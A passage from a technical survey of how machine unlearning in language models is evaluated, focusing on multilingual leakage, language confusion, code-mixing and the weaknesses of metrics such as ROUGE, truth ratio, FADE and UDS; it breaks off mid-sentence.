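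A model can give the Chinese answer a high normalized probability and still rarely write it. Suppose the answer has ten tokens. The first has a probability of only 0.02, because the question is in English, and the other nine have 0.95 each. The normalized probability is 0.65, but the model would begin this way in only one reply in 50. Once it has begun, it finishes the answer correctly 63% of the time. A user who asks for a Chinese answer, or supplies its first character, could therefore obtain the fact quite easily. To estimate how often the model reveals the fact without that help, the tester needs the unnormalized product of the token probabilities, which is about 0.013.

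Hwang and colleagues report a real but milder case of uneven forgetting. They trained a model on profiles in five languages and applied gradient ascent to the English ones. The lower of their two forget-set scores fell to between 0.87 and 0.92 in English, depending on the settings. In Chinese and Korean, both scores stayed at 1.00.

### Unequal token counts

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages and relied on the normalized probability and the truth ratio, because ROUGE works badly in languages such as Arabic and Farsi.

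But normalization brings its own problem, because a model's tokenizer may split a sentence into far more tokens in one language than in another. Suppose that an answer has 8 tokens in English and 24 in Hindi, and that the model gives both versions the same total probability:

| | English, 8 tokens | Hindi, 24 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, total probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False answer, total probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
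| Right answer, normalized | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| False answer, normalized | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Truth ratio | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The model seems to retain the fact better in Hindi if we measure normalized probability, but it seems to have unlearned more of the fact in Hindi if we measure the truth ratio. The right answer is exactly ten times as probable as the false one in both languages, so both differences come from the token counts.

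Forget quality is less affected by this because it compares two models on the same texts. If a longer tokenization pulls all the ratios towards 1 in the same way for both models, the gap between their curves stays the same. But forget quality before unlearning still varies with the language. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for Llama 3 in English, 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ in Hindi and 8 × 10⁻¹² in romanized Hindi. All three values count as failures. But if a method raised each of them to 10⁻¹⁰, progress measured by the factor of increase would be 100,000 times greater in Hindi than in romanized Hindi.

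A tester can avoid most of these errors by comparing the unlearned model with the retain-only model within each language, instead of comparing raw scores across languages.

### FADE: comparing whole distributions

Cho and colleagues propose a measure without a fixed reference answer. Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE, asks whether the unlearned model and the retain-only model would write the same things with the same probabilities. It works as follows:

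1. For each forget question, draw 100 answers from the retain-only model and 100 from the unlearned model by plain random sampling.
2. Compute the log-probability of every answer under both models.
3. For the retain-only model's answers, average the amount by which their log-probability is higher under the retain-only model than under the unlearned one. Do the reverse for the unlearned model's answers.
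4. Add the absolute values of the two averages.

The result estimates a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Even two retain-only models differ a little, so Cho and colleagues trained three with different random seeds and used the FADE between them as the realistic target.

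They tested five methods on TOFU: gradient ascent, gradient difference, negative preference optimization, direct preference optimization and inverted hinge loss, which lowers the probability of each reference token relative to the most probable alternative. None came close to the target. The two preference methods often levelled off far from it, and the two gradient methods moved further away as unlearning continued. Inverted hinge loss had nearly perfect scores on the 20-author set for forget quality and TOFU's measure of usefulness, but when asked about the profession of one author's father, the model repeated the word "the".

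For the same question, the retain-only model, which was not trained on the answer, produced answers that included videographer, dermatologist and massage therapist as the father's job. Retain-only models trained with other seeds also gave these answers a fair probability. The negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed) of the videographer answer was 1.2 under the first retain-only model, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30. It rose to 14.4 after direct preference optimization, a probability of less than one in a million, and to 1,856 after gradient ascent.

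FADE measures distance from the retain-only model, which is not the same as leakage. An invented example makes the difference visible. The columns give each model's probabilities for its answer about Melanie Ball's degree, and the last row follows from the formula:

| Answer | Retain-only model | Model that refuses | Model that still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| bachelor's | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| master's (true) | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
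| doctorate | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "I do not know" | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| FADE | 0 | 7.7 | 2.9 |

The model that reveals the degree almost every time scores better than the one that almost always refuses. A refusal does depart from the ideal, and an outsider may infer from it that someone has removed the data, so this result does not make FADE wrong. But a rise in FADE after unlearning cannot show that the fact is still accessible.

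FADE could detect some changes of language that a score based on a fixed English answer misses. If the unlearned model often replies in Chinese to an English question, the samples will include Chinese replies, and the retain-only model will probably give them a low probability. FADE would still not show whether those replies contain the fact. The sample can also miss rare leaks: if the model answers in Chinese 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 answers will be in Chinese. Like any other score, FADE misses leaks through questions that the tester did not ask.

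The main practical limit is the need for a retain-only model, which developers of large commercial models do not have. The tester also has to sample 80,000 answers for TOFU's 20-author set and score each under two models. *TILDE* (2026), which presents a method for removing concepts from image generators, has since used FADE as one of its measures. Researchers in that setting can train a retain-only model for comparison.

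### Tests of the scores themselves

Dorna and colleagues compared 12 scores on their pools of informed and uninformed models, the test in which ROUGE reached an AUC of 0.79. The truth ratio separated the pools best, with an AUC of 0.95, followed by a group of scores between 0.92 and 0.93 that included extraction strength. The normalized probability of the reference answer reached 0.82, and that of a paraphrase only 0.71. The gap between the paraphrase's probability and the truth ratio suggests that the truth ratio separates the pools well mainly because it includes a comparison with false answers. This comparison probably helps by canceling out how fluent a model is in the answer template.

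They also tested robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models from a published collection of more than 450. In the relearning test, they trained the unlearned models and a retain-only model on the forget set for one pass. If an unlearned model's score rises faster than the retain-only model's, the unlearned model probably still held the fact despite its low earlier score. In the quantization test, they stored the models' weights with less precision. This adds no knowledge, so a higher score afterwards is also a reason to doubt the earlier one. Extraction strength ranked first when they combined faithfulness and robustness.

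*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests the model's internal activations instead. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) runs three models on the same question and reference answer: the full model (trained on all the data), the retain-only model and the unlearned model. The tester copies the retain-only model's activations at one layer into the full model, lets the full model finish its computation, and measures the drop in the log-probability of the words that state the fact. This drop shows how much information about the fact is present at that layer in the full model but missing from the retain-only model. The tester then repeats the process with the unlearned model's activations. A drop as large as the first means that unlearning has removed the fact at that layer, while no drop means that the fact is still there.

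UDS divides the second drop by the first, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and averages over the layers that hold the fact, giving more weight to those that hold more of it. In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had supposedly forgotten that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13 the two drops were 1.299 and 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21, which means that most of the knowledge was still recoverable from the activations.

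Lee, Kim and Jo compared UDS with 19 other scores, using 60 informed and uninformed models and 150 unlearned ones. UDS had the highest AUC, 0.97, and the highest overall score. A tester without a retain-only model can still run the second half of the procedure, which ranked the 150 models in almost the same order. But the method needs full access to the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, so it cannot test a model that is available only through a chat interface.

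*Open-MMUnlearning* repeated the exercise with 13 scores on the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Here the winner was BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation that counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer. The table gives the AUC first and then the overall score, which combines it with robustness:

| Score | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | *Open-MMUnlearning* |
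|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | – | 0.97 / 0.95 | – |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.88 | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | – | – | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| BLEU | – | – | 0.91 / 0.95 |

BLEU ranked first because of its robustness, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the plain probability both had a higher AUC for detecting knowledge. ROUGE's relearning score was 0.48 in the first study, 0.20 in the second and 0.96 in the third, and differences of this size determine the overall ranking.

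Several things could explain these differences. The third study used other data and a larger model with image input. All three studies test a score's robustness only on models that count as unlearned by that same score, so different scores are tested on different sets of models. The formulas also differ. Dorna and colleagues deduct points only when an unlearned model regains more than the retain-only model learns, while Lee, Kim and Jo also deduct points when it regains less. Lee, Kim and Jo's formula is more lenient when the model regains more, so it can explain ROUGE's lower result only if many models regained less. Otherwise the cause must be the different set of unlearned models.

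The rankings therefore do not show that one family of scores is better in general. The AUC figures from the two text-only studies agree more closely, and the truth ratio does better in them than plain probability or ROUGE.

None of these experiments varied the language. Dorna and colleagues trained their informed models on the original answers, on paraphrases or on biographies, and varied the learning rate and the length of training. Lee, Kim and Jo used the same English benchmark, and UDS measures the probability of English words. The main text of *Open-MMUnlearning* mentions paraphrased questions and longer answers, but no second language. The truth ratio's AUC of 0.95 was therefore measured only on English facts and English reference answers. Researchers could extend the test by training some of the informed models on the facts only in Chinese, then checking whether these models still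 rank above the uninformed ones when scored with English reference answers.

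## When the model answers in another language

A model that has unlearned Melanie Ball's profile in English may answer an English question about her in Chinese, and an overlap score can't detect the fact in that answer. Answering in a language other than the one the question calls for is called language confusion.

### Language confusion in ordinary models

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* to describe a fault in models that had not gone through unlearning. For example, a user writes in Arabic and the model replies in English. The wrong language can appear throughout the response, in a few lines or in single words. They distinguish this from code-switching, the normal alternation between languages among bilingual people.

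One study tested models in 15 languages and used a language-detection program to check every line of each response. When users wrote in the language they wanted back, Llama 3 70B used that language throughout in only 46% of responses, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the Llama models used the wrong language, they mostly switched to English, and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still gives defaulting to English as its example of this error.

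By 2025 language confusion was rare in the leading commercial models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested them on translation into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. They found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of responses from GPT-5-Chat and 2.27% of those from Qwen3-235B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Training in one language seems to cause much of the problem. Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, on English instructions alone. This made the model favour English even when users wrote in other languages, and the share of its responses entirely in the user's language fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When they used a mixture with 10% of the data in other languages, the share rose to 98.3%. Unlearning in English alone can instead make a model less likely to respond in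 English.

### Unlearning in English only

Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote seven questions about each of 40 invented people, with questions and answers in Chinese, English, German, Korean and Russian. They fine-tuned Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Qwen2, a multilingual model from Alibaba, on all five languages until recall was almost perfect. Then they applied gradient ascent or gradient difference, using only the English pairs.

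Llama 2 kept answering in the language of the question, but Qwen2 answered almost everything in Chinese, including questions in German, Korean and Russian. When Hwang and colleagues asked in German about Melanie Ball's education, the unlearned Qwen2 replied in Chinese that she had graduated from high school. The German reference answer states the same fact, but the reply scored 0 on both exact match and ROUGE.

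These zeros are partly due to the wording of the reference answers. They all use "this person" instead of a name, so a Chinese reply shares no words with them. TOFU's reference answers often repeat the author's name, so a Chinese reply that kept the name in Latin letters would still earn some credit.

### The N-Mix score

Hwang and colleagues introduced the N-Mix score to measure how much of an answer is in the wrong language. A program cuts the answer into overlapping runs of three to six units, and a language detector identifies the language of each run. The score is 0 for an answer entirely in the language of the question and 100 for one entirely in another language. The program leaves out shorter runs because the detector is unreliable on them.

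Take the mixed answer "This person works as contador en una empresa", which gives the person's job as an accountant at a company. Suppose that the units are words and that the detector assigns each run to the language of most of its words, or to English if there is a tie:

| Length of run | Runs in the answer | Spanish runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 40% |
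| 5 words | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 words | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Averaging the four shares gives an N-Mix of 43. Under the same assumptions, "This person works as a contador" scores 0 because no run has a Spanish majority, even though the sentence's only Spanish word states the fact. N-Mix is therefore better at detecting answers that change language completely than answers that switch only for the key word.

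After English-only unlearning, the average N-Mix was 79.14 for Qwen2 and 0.27 for Llama 2. Qwen2's average includes a score of 0 for Chinese questions, where Chinese is the right language to answer in. Its scores for the other four languages were between 96 and 100.

Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 on profiles in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. This time the model answered English questions in Spanish, with an N-Mix of 99.14. N-Mix was 9.36 for German questions and less than 1 for the other three languages. Language confusion after unlearning is therefore not limited to Chinese or to Alibaba's models.

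### What the Chinese answers contained

To find out whether the answers still revealed the facts, Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge model and told it to accept the right content in any language. The table shows Qwen2's results after gradient difference at the highest strength tested:

| Question language | N-Mix | Forget set, exact match | Forget set, judge | Retain set, exact match | Retain set, judge |
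|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| English | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| German | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Korean | 96 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 100 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Qwen2 answered Chinese questions in Chinese, and for these questions exact match and the judge model agreed on the forget set. For the other four languages, exact match counted every fact in the forget set as forgotten, while the judge model found the fact in about half of the answers.

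These scores rest on few answers. All of the forget scores are multiples of 1/14, which suggests 14 forget questions per language, or two people with seven questions each. The published examples fit this, since those from the forget set concern only Melanie Ball and Susan Ashley. (One retain example also names Melanie Ball, but with the birth date that another example gives for Rick Thomas, so the name is probably a mistake.)

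Assuming 14 questions per language, the judge model found 26 missed leaks among the 56 forget answers in the four affected languages. Some of these leaks may be lucky guesses. One answer changes a score by 0.07, so the difference between 0.43 in German and 0.36 in Russian means little.

Across all five languages, the judge model gave Qwen2 0.50 on the forget set and 0.92 on the retain set. Unlearning had partly worked, because Qwen2 no longer gave the right answer to about half of the forget questions but still did for most retain questions. Llama 3.1 had similar scores of 0.53 and 0.89. Its Spanish answer about Susan Ashley, a pilot born in Mexico, gave the right birthplace but wrongly described her as an accountant.

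### Exact match agrees with the judge model, but ROUGE doesn't

Hwang and colleagues argue that the judge model is reliable because its scores for Llama 2, which kept to the right language, agree with those based on reference answers. Llama 2's forget scores show that this depends on which score is used:

| Question language | Exact match | ROUGE | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
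| German | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Exact match and the judge model differ by one answer in English and agree in the other four languages. ROUGE is far higher than both, except in Chinese.

The answer templates explain the English figure. If Llama 2 gives the wrong hobby in "This person loves kayaking", three of the four words still match the reference answer. Across the seven English templates, an answer with the wrong fact averages about 0.80. With 5 of 14 answers right and the other 9 at 0.80, the average is 0.87, which matches the reported figure.

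In Chinese, ROUGE equals exact match in all published results, apparently because the scoring program split the text only at spaces. The Thai results also suggest this, since the reference answers have one space, before the fact, and wrong answers seem to have received exactly half a point. When Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 on exact match in Thai, it scored 0.75 on ROUGE.

This can reverse comparisons between languages. Llama 2 seems to have forgotten most in Chinese when scored with ROUGE, but it forgot most in English when scored by the judge model. Hwang and colleagues had applied unlearning only in English.

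### Would a tester have noticed?

In the four affected languages, Qwen2's exact-match scores were also close to zero on the retain set. A tester who checked those scores would not have concluded that unlearning had worked, but might have wrongly concluded that it had ruined the model, as plain gradient ascent did in MUSE. Reading a few answers would have shown that the model was answering in another language.

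Hwang and colleagues are right that overlap scores missed leaks here, but the same scores contained a warning. The mistake is harder to notice in a benchmark designed to measure how far forgetting spreads, because low scores in other languages are expected there.

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, built such a benchmark. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on facts in ten languages and then applied each unlearning method in one language at a time. They found that forgetting spread to languages in which the model was supposed to keep the facts, and that a model could lose facts closely related to the forgotten ones while scoring almost as well as before on a general benchmark.

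Language confusion could produce both patterns without any loss of knowledge. Two of the three main scores, exact match and ROUGE-L, compare the output with a reference answer in the language of the question. The third measures the similarity of multilingual embeddings, which makes it somewhat less sensitive to the language of the answer. Shao and colleagues excluded judge models from their main comparison because a judge's standards may vary with the language. Counting answers in the wrong language would help show how much of the apparent forgetting is real.

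### Why the model changes language

Hwang and colleagues suggest that language confusion arises because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the English answer but not of its translations. In a model that represents English and Chinese in similar ways, Chinese words with the same meaning can replace the English ones. In Llama 2, where the languages are less closely connected, the probability moves to other English words, and the model gives wrong answers in English.

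They tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of internal representations are arranged. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are the same. They compared English with each of the other languages in the first layer of each model:

| Model | Closest to English | Next closest | Language the model switched to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Chinese, 0.90 | German, 0.87 | Chinese |
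| Llama 3.1 | Spanish, 0.94 | German, 0.93 | Spanish |
| Llama 2 | Russian, 0.83 | Chinese and German, 0.75 | none |

Both models that switched languages switched to the one closest to English, as the explanation predicts, but this is weak evidence. The margins are only 0.03 and 0.01, and a random choice among four languages would match the prediction for both models one time in 16. Llama 2's value for Russian is also almost the same as Qwen2's values for Korean and Russian, which are both 0.84.

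The choice of layer is another weakness. According to research reviewed in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), multilingual models represent meaning independently of language mainly in their middle layers. Similarity in those layers would be a better test of the explanation.

Two control experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, Hwang and colleagues used only English for fine-tuning and unlearning. N-Mix was at most 0.13 for both Llama 2 and Qwen2. Qwen2 therefore does not switch to Chinese whenever unlearning suppresses its English answers. In this study, it switched only after also learning the answers in other languages.

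Hwang and colleagues are too optimistic about ROUGE in concluding that testers can rely on reference answers when there is no language confusion. In this control, Qwen2 had a forget score of 0.21 by exact match (3 of 14 answers) but 0.81 by ROUGE, because the templates were still intact.

In the other control, they applied unlearning in all five languages. N-Mix averaged 0.40 for Qwen2 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1, so language confusion almost disappeared. This fits the explanation, because unlearning had suppressed the answers in every language the model was fine-tuned on. But developers rarely know all the languages in which a model has learned a fact. And a model with a low N-Mix answers in the right language but may still retain the facts.

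The explanation can account for Llama 3.1, which switched languages almost only on English questions, but not for all of Qwen2's switches. Qwen2 also answered German, Korean and Russian questions in Chinese, although nobody had directly suppressed the answers in those languages. It did so on the retain set too.

The templates may have contributed to the switch on retain questions. All of the English reference answers begin with "This person" or "This person's", so making that opening less probable for the forget set probably makes it less probable for the retain set too. The first word strongly affects the language of the rest. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) replaced only the first token in the wrong language in confused responses from Llama 3 8B, and the share of responses entirely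 in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%.

However, gradient difference should have counteracted this effect, because it keeps training the model on retain answers with the same opening. Its results were almost the same as plain gradient ascent's, and Hwang and colleagues' published results don't explain why.

Zhang and colleagues describe a mechanism that might help to explain the Korean and Russian questions. A model stores an output vector for each token, and the token's score at each step is the product of three numbers:

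token score = length of the model's internal vector × length of the token's vector × cosine of the angle between them

When two tokens fit the context equally well and their cosine is positive, the one with the longer vector gets a higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% with the longest vectors, compared with 4.61% of tokens in Latin script and 0.14% of those in other scripts. Chinese tokens may therefore have an advantage over Korean and Russian ones. But Zhang and colleagues point out that vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors. They also studied a newer Qwen model that had not gone through unlearning.

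When a model switches language, a token in the right language is usually still among its most probable choices. At the points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching, such a token was among the top three in 99.29% of cases. Marchisio and colleagues found that switches tend to happen where several next words have similar probabilities, though they examined only nine such points. Gradient ascent could create points like these by lowering the probability of the usual English word.

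Research on models' layers suggests how a model can retain a fact when its output language changes. Nie and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B favors English words through most of its layers, even when answering in another language, and switches to the target language only in the last few. In confused responses, it fails to make this switch. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning, too, acts mainly in the later layers and leaves the representations shared between languages largely intact. By adding a single correction to a model's activations while it ran, they recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B.

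These results do not directly test Hwang and colleagues' explanation, because Xiang and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimization. That method gives the model a refusal as a replacement answer, whereas gradient ascent gives it no replacement.

*TLPO* (2026) reviews methods developers can use to reduce language confusion, including further training and blocking tokens in the wrong language. After unlearning, such a fix could hide the leak without removing the fact. If a developer blocked Qwen2's Chinese tokens, its English answers might be right or wrong, but its weights would not change.

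### One foreign word in an English answer

A model can also answer in the language of the question but switch languages for the word that states the fact. This is code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one answer. In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found it in models that had gone through unlearning in four languages at once. Asked in English about a person's fear of wolves, the model completed the answer with "wolves" before unlearning. After unlearning, the most probable next word was "lobos", Spanish for wolves.

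They published nine code-mixed answers from Google's Gemma3-12B after negative preference optimization, all about an invented person named Terrance Costa. Seven of them reveal the right fact and two do not. The table shows six of the nine, with ROUGE-L recall calculated by ignoring capitals and counting "Costa's" as one word:

| Fact in the reference answer | What the model wrote instead | Reveals the fact? | ROUGE-L recall |
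|---|---|---|---|
| fear of wolves | "Fear of lobos" | yes | 0.88 |
| spring | "la primavera" | yes | 0.83 |
| reading | a Chinese phrase about climbing cliffs | no | 0.80 |
| teacher | "profesora" | yes | 0.43 |
| teacher | "jardineira" (gardener) | no | 0.29 |
| watching the sunrise | a Spanish phrase about enjoying the view of the dawn | yes | 0.13 |

Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that ROUGE-L does not count such answers as equivalent to the reference answer. The scores in the table are not always low, however, because they mostly depend on how much of the English template the model kept. "Terrance Costa's favorite season is la primavera" scores 0.83, as would the false answer "Terrance Costa's favorite season is winter". Overlap scores fall to zero when the whole answer changes language, as with Qwen2, but can stay high with code-mixing, where they no longer show whether the fact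 is right.

A probability score can also miss such leaks, because a model that puts more probability on "lobos" puts less on "wolves". In one test of Gemma3-12B after negative preference optimization, the average normalized probability of the forget answers fell from almost 1.00 to 0.48, but a judge model still found the right fact in 83% of the outputs. Code-mixing may explain part of this gap, as may rewording in the same language.

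The Spanish answers also show a limit of unlearning in several languages. Neither of the two language sets that μ²-Bench uses for fine-tuning and unlearning includes Spanish, so the model must have transferred the facts to Spanish by itself. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen2 switched to Chinese only after it had learned the answers in several languages, but learning in several languages does not seem necessary for single words. The two studies used different models and unlearning methods, and either could have caused the difference.

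The templates differ as well. The English answers in μ²-Bench begin with the person's name, which can stay the same in every language. In most of the published examples, the switch to another language comes later in the sentence. This fits the idea that the shared opening "This person" helped cause whole answers in Chinese, but nobody has tested this by changing only the templates.

Code-mixing is also harder to notice than a complete change of language. Hwang and colleagues chose the settings for each unlearning method so that the probability of the retain answers stayed at or above about 90% of its original value. The retain set would therefore give no warning like the near-zero scores for Qwen2. A language detector might miss a single foreign word, as in the "contador" example. The published answers show that such leaks occur, but μ²-Bench does not report how often.

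## Questions in other languages and scripts

Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, a model that had unlearned this fact in English named an invented Persian prize when asked in English about his awards. When asked the same question in French, it named the Prix Goncourt.

Both answers were in the right language. Scoring the English one as forgotten would be correct, because the model leaks the information only when asked in French.

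### Routes to a fact

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, call each pair of question language and answer language a route. Their benchmark, built mainly from TOFU, covers 174 combinations of language and script. Chinese, for example, counts twice because it has simplified and traditional characters.

They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on the facts in each of 27 languages separately, producing 81 models. For each of these, they trained a matching retain-only model, then applied three unlearning methods in the fine-tuning language. They tested a subset of the 30,276 possible routes, changing only the question language, only the answer language, or both. They repeated the first two tests with English in place of the fine-tuning language.

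The score starts from the normalized probability of the reference answer and places it on a scale with two fixed points:

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO)

Here pFT is the probability of the answer under the fine-tuned model before unlearning, pO is its probability under the retain-only model, and pU is its probability under the unlearned model. R, called residual access, is 1 if unlearning changed nothing and 0 if the unlearned model gives the answer the same probability as a model that never learned the fact. Removal is 1 − R, written as a percentage.

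The following probabilities are invented. They describe a model that has unlearned Melanie Ball's profile in English, with question and answer in the same language in each row:

| Language | pFT | pO | pU | R | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 95% |
| German | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 150% |

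The model has lost most of what it learned in Hindi but retains half of what it learned in German. pU is highest in Hindi, but it overstates what the model retains there, since the retain-only model also gives the Hindi answer a high probability. This may be because the answer splits into many easily predicted tokens.

In the Chinese row, removal exceeds 100% because unlearning pushes the answer below the retain-only level. A value above 100% can hide leaks in an average. Average removal across the three languages other than English is 97%, even though half the access in German remains.

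R becomes unstable when the model learned little in a language, because the denominator is then close to zero. Skow and colleagues therefore count a route only if pFT is at least 0.10 and exceeds pO by at least 0.05. When question and answer were both in another language, between 36 and 117 of the 173 other languages met these conditions, depending on the model, so the results for these routes cover only those languages.

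### How far forgetting carries over

Fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the reference answers by an average of 0.82 across the three models when the question and answer were both in that language. The rise was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when both were. The learned facts therefore transferred much better to questions in a new language than to answers in one.

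To compare unlearning methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped each run at the first checkpoint that had removed at least 95% of the access on the trained route. Without such a rule, a method that simply ran for longer would seem to transfer better. SimNPO, in the table below, is a variant of negative preference optimization that makes no comparison with the original model. The first three rows give average removal:

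| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained route | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

RMU seems to work perfectly on the route used in training. When the question and answer are both in another language, it removes only 63.5% of the access to the targeted knowledge on average, and in the worst language three quarters of the access remains. Gradient difference removes more than 100% on average, but less than 90% in more than a quarter of the other languages.

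A tester can't solve this by adding one difficult language to the test. With RMU, the unlearned material remained most accessible in Russian for 27 of 70 models and in English for 10. With SimNPO, no language gave the most access for more than five of the 70, and the most frequent was Kannada, a language of southern India.

Skow and colleagues also found that the languages that gained most from fine-tuning tended to lose most in unlearning, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.99 when only the question language changed. The correlation is less informative than it looks because both the gain and the loss include pFT. A language with a high pFT has more to lose, and it can lose the most while still keeping much of its access.

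### The same language in another script

Hindi is usually written in the Devanagari script, but many people type it in Roman letters. Skow and colleagues applied unlearning with Hindi questions in Roman letters and answers in Devanagari. One question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, another invented author, mainly writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When they wrote the same question in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

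The language, the meaning and the scored answer were the same in both cases. A report that identified the test language only as "Hindi" could therefore show almost complete forgetting or almost none, depending on how the tester typed the question.

The average over 318 facts shows the same pattern as that single question. Skow and colleagues ran unlearning in both directions, with two methods on two model families. When the test questions were in the same script as the unlearning questions, the answer's negative log-likelihood rose by 6.05 more for SimNPO and 8.26 more for RMU. A difference of 6.05 corresponds to a factor of about 420 in probability. Every run lasted 100 updates, regardless of how much the model had forgotten by then, so longer training might change the size of the gap.

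### Unlearning in every language

An obvious remedy is to unlearn the facts in every language the model learned them in. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models, each fine-tuned in six languages. They asked questions in all six and used a judge model to check the answers for leaks. They counted an answer as full leakage if it contained everything in the reference answer, and measured retain damage as the average drop in the probability of the retain answers.

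| Unlearning in | Full leakage | Gibberish | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best three languages | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Moving from English alone to all six languages cut full leakage by three quarters, but the share of gibberish answers to questions about the forget set rose more than fivefold. Gibberish doesn't reveal a fact, but it departs from the ideal, since a model trained only on the retain set would usually give a fluent wrong answer.

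Skow and colleagues write that unlearning in all languages also does more damage to retained facts. Their figures support this only in comparison with unlearning in the best three languages, since unlearning in English alone did almost the same damage. They chose the best three after seeing the results, which a developer could not do.

The choice of languages makes a large difference. On Qwen3 models fine-tuned in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, the best set of three languages left 34% of the access in the other three, and the worst left 66%. Combining the three languages that worked best individually did not reliably produce a good set.

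COVER, a method for choosing languages in advance, uses the model's internal representations of harmless questions to measure how much closer a question is to its own translation than to the most similar other question. It then looks for a set of languages that together lie close to all the remaining ones. Compared with the average set of three languages, COVER reduced residual access in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3% on TOFU. On real news articles, the reductions were only 2.6% and 6.1% for two models when the test began at the start of an article.

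On models fine-tuned in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, unlearning in three languages selected with COVER met the 95% rule in those three. But across all six, about 25% of the answers still leaked the whole reference answer, and about half disclosed at least part of it. Some of the partial disclosures may be guesses, which can't be ruled out without matching figures for a retain-only model.

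The same experiments show how common language confusion is outside the cases that Hwang and colleagues studied in 2025. Before unlearning, more than 99% of the models' answers were entirely in the requested language. After unlearning, the judge model flagged 6.5% to 12.9% of answers for code-switching (not being in the requested language), depending on the model and the languages chosen.

The leakage figures include facts stated in the wrong language because the judge counted them, but R excludes these facts because it measures only the probability of an answer in the route's language. Skow and colleagues do not report how many code-switched answers contained the fact.

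### Scoring facts instead of languages

Most multilingual tests produce one score per language. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores can't show whether the same facts survive in different languages. If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly in English and 50% in German, it may have lost the same half of the facts in both languages, or it may still know every fact in one language or the other.

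They propose two scores that follow each fact across languages. Both can use a judge model's verdict, SE, which is 1 if the answer to question i in language l is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first step is a forgetting score for each fact over a set of languages L:
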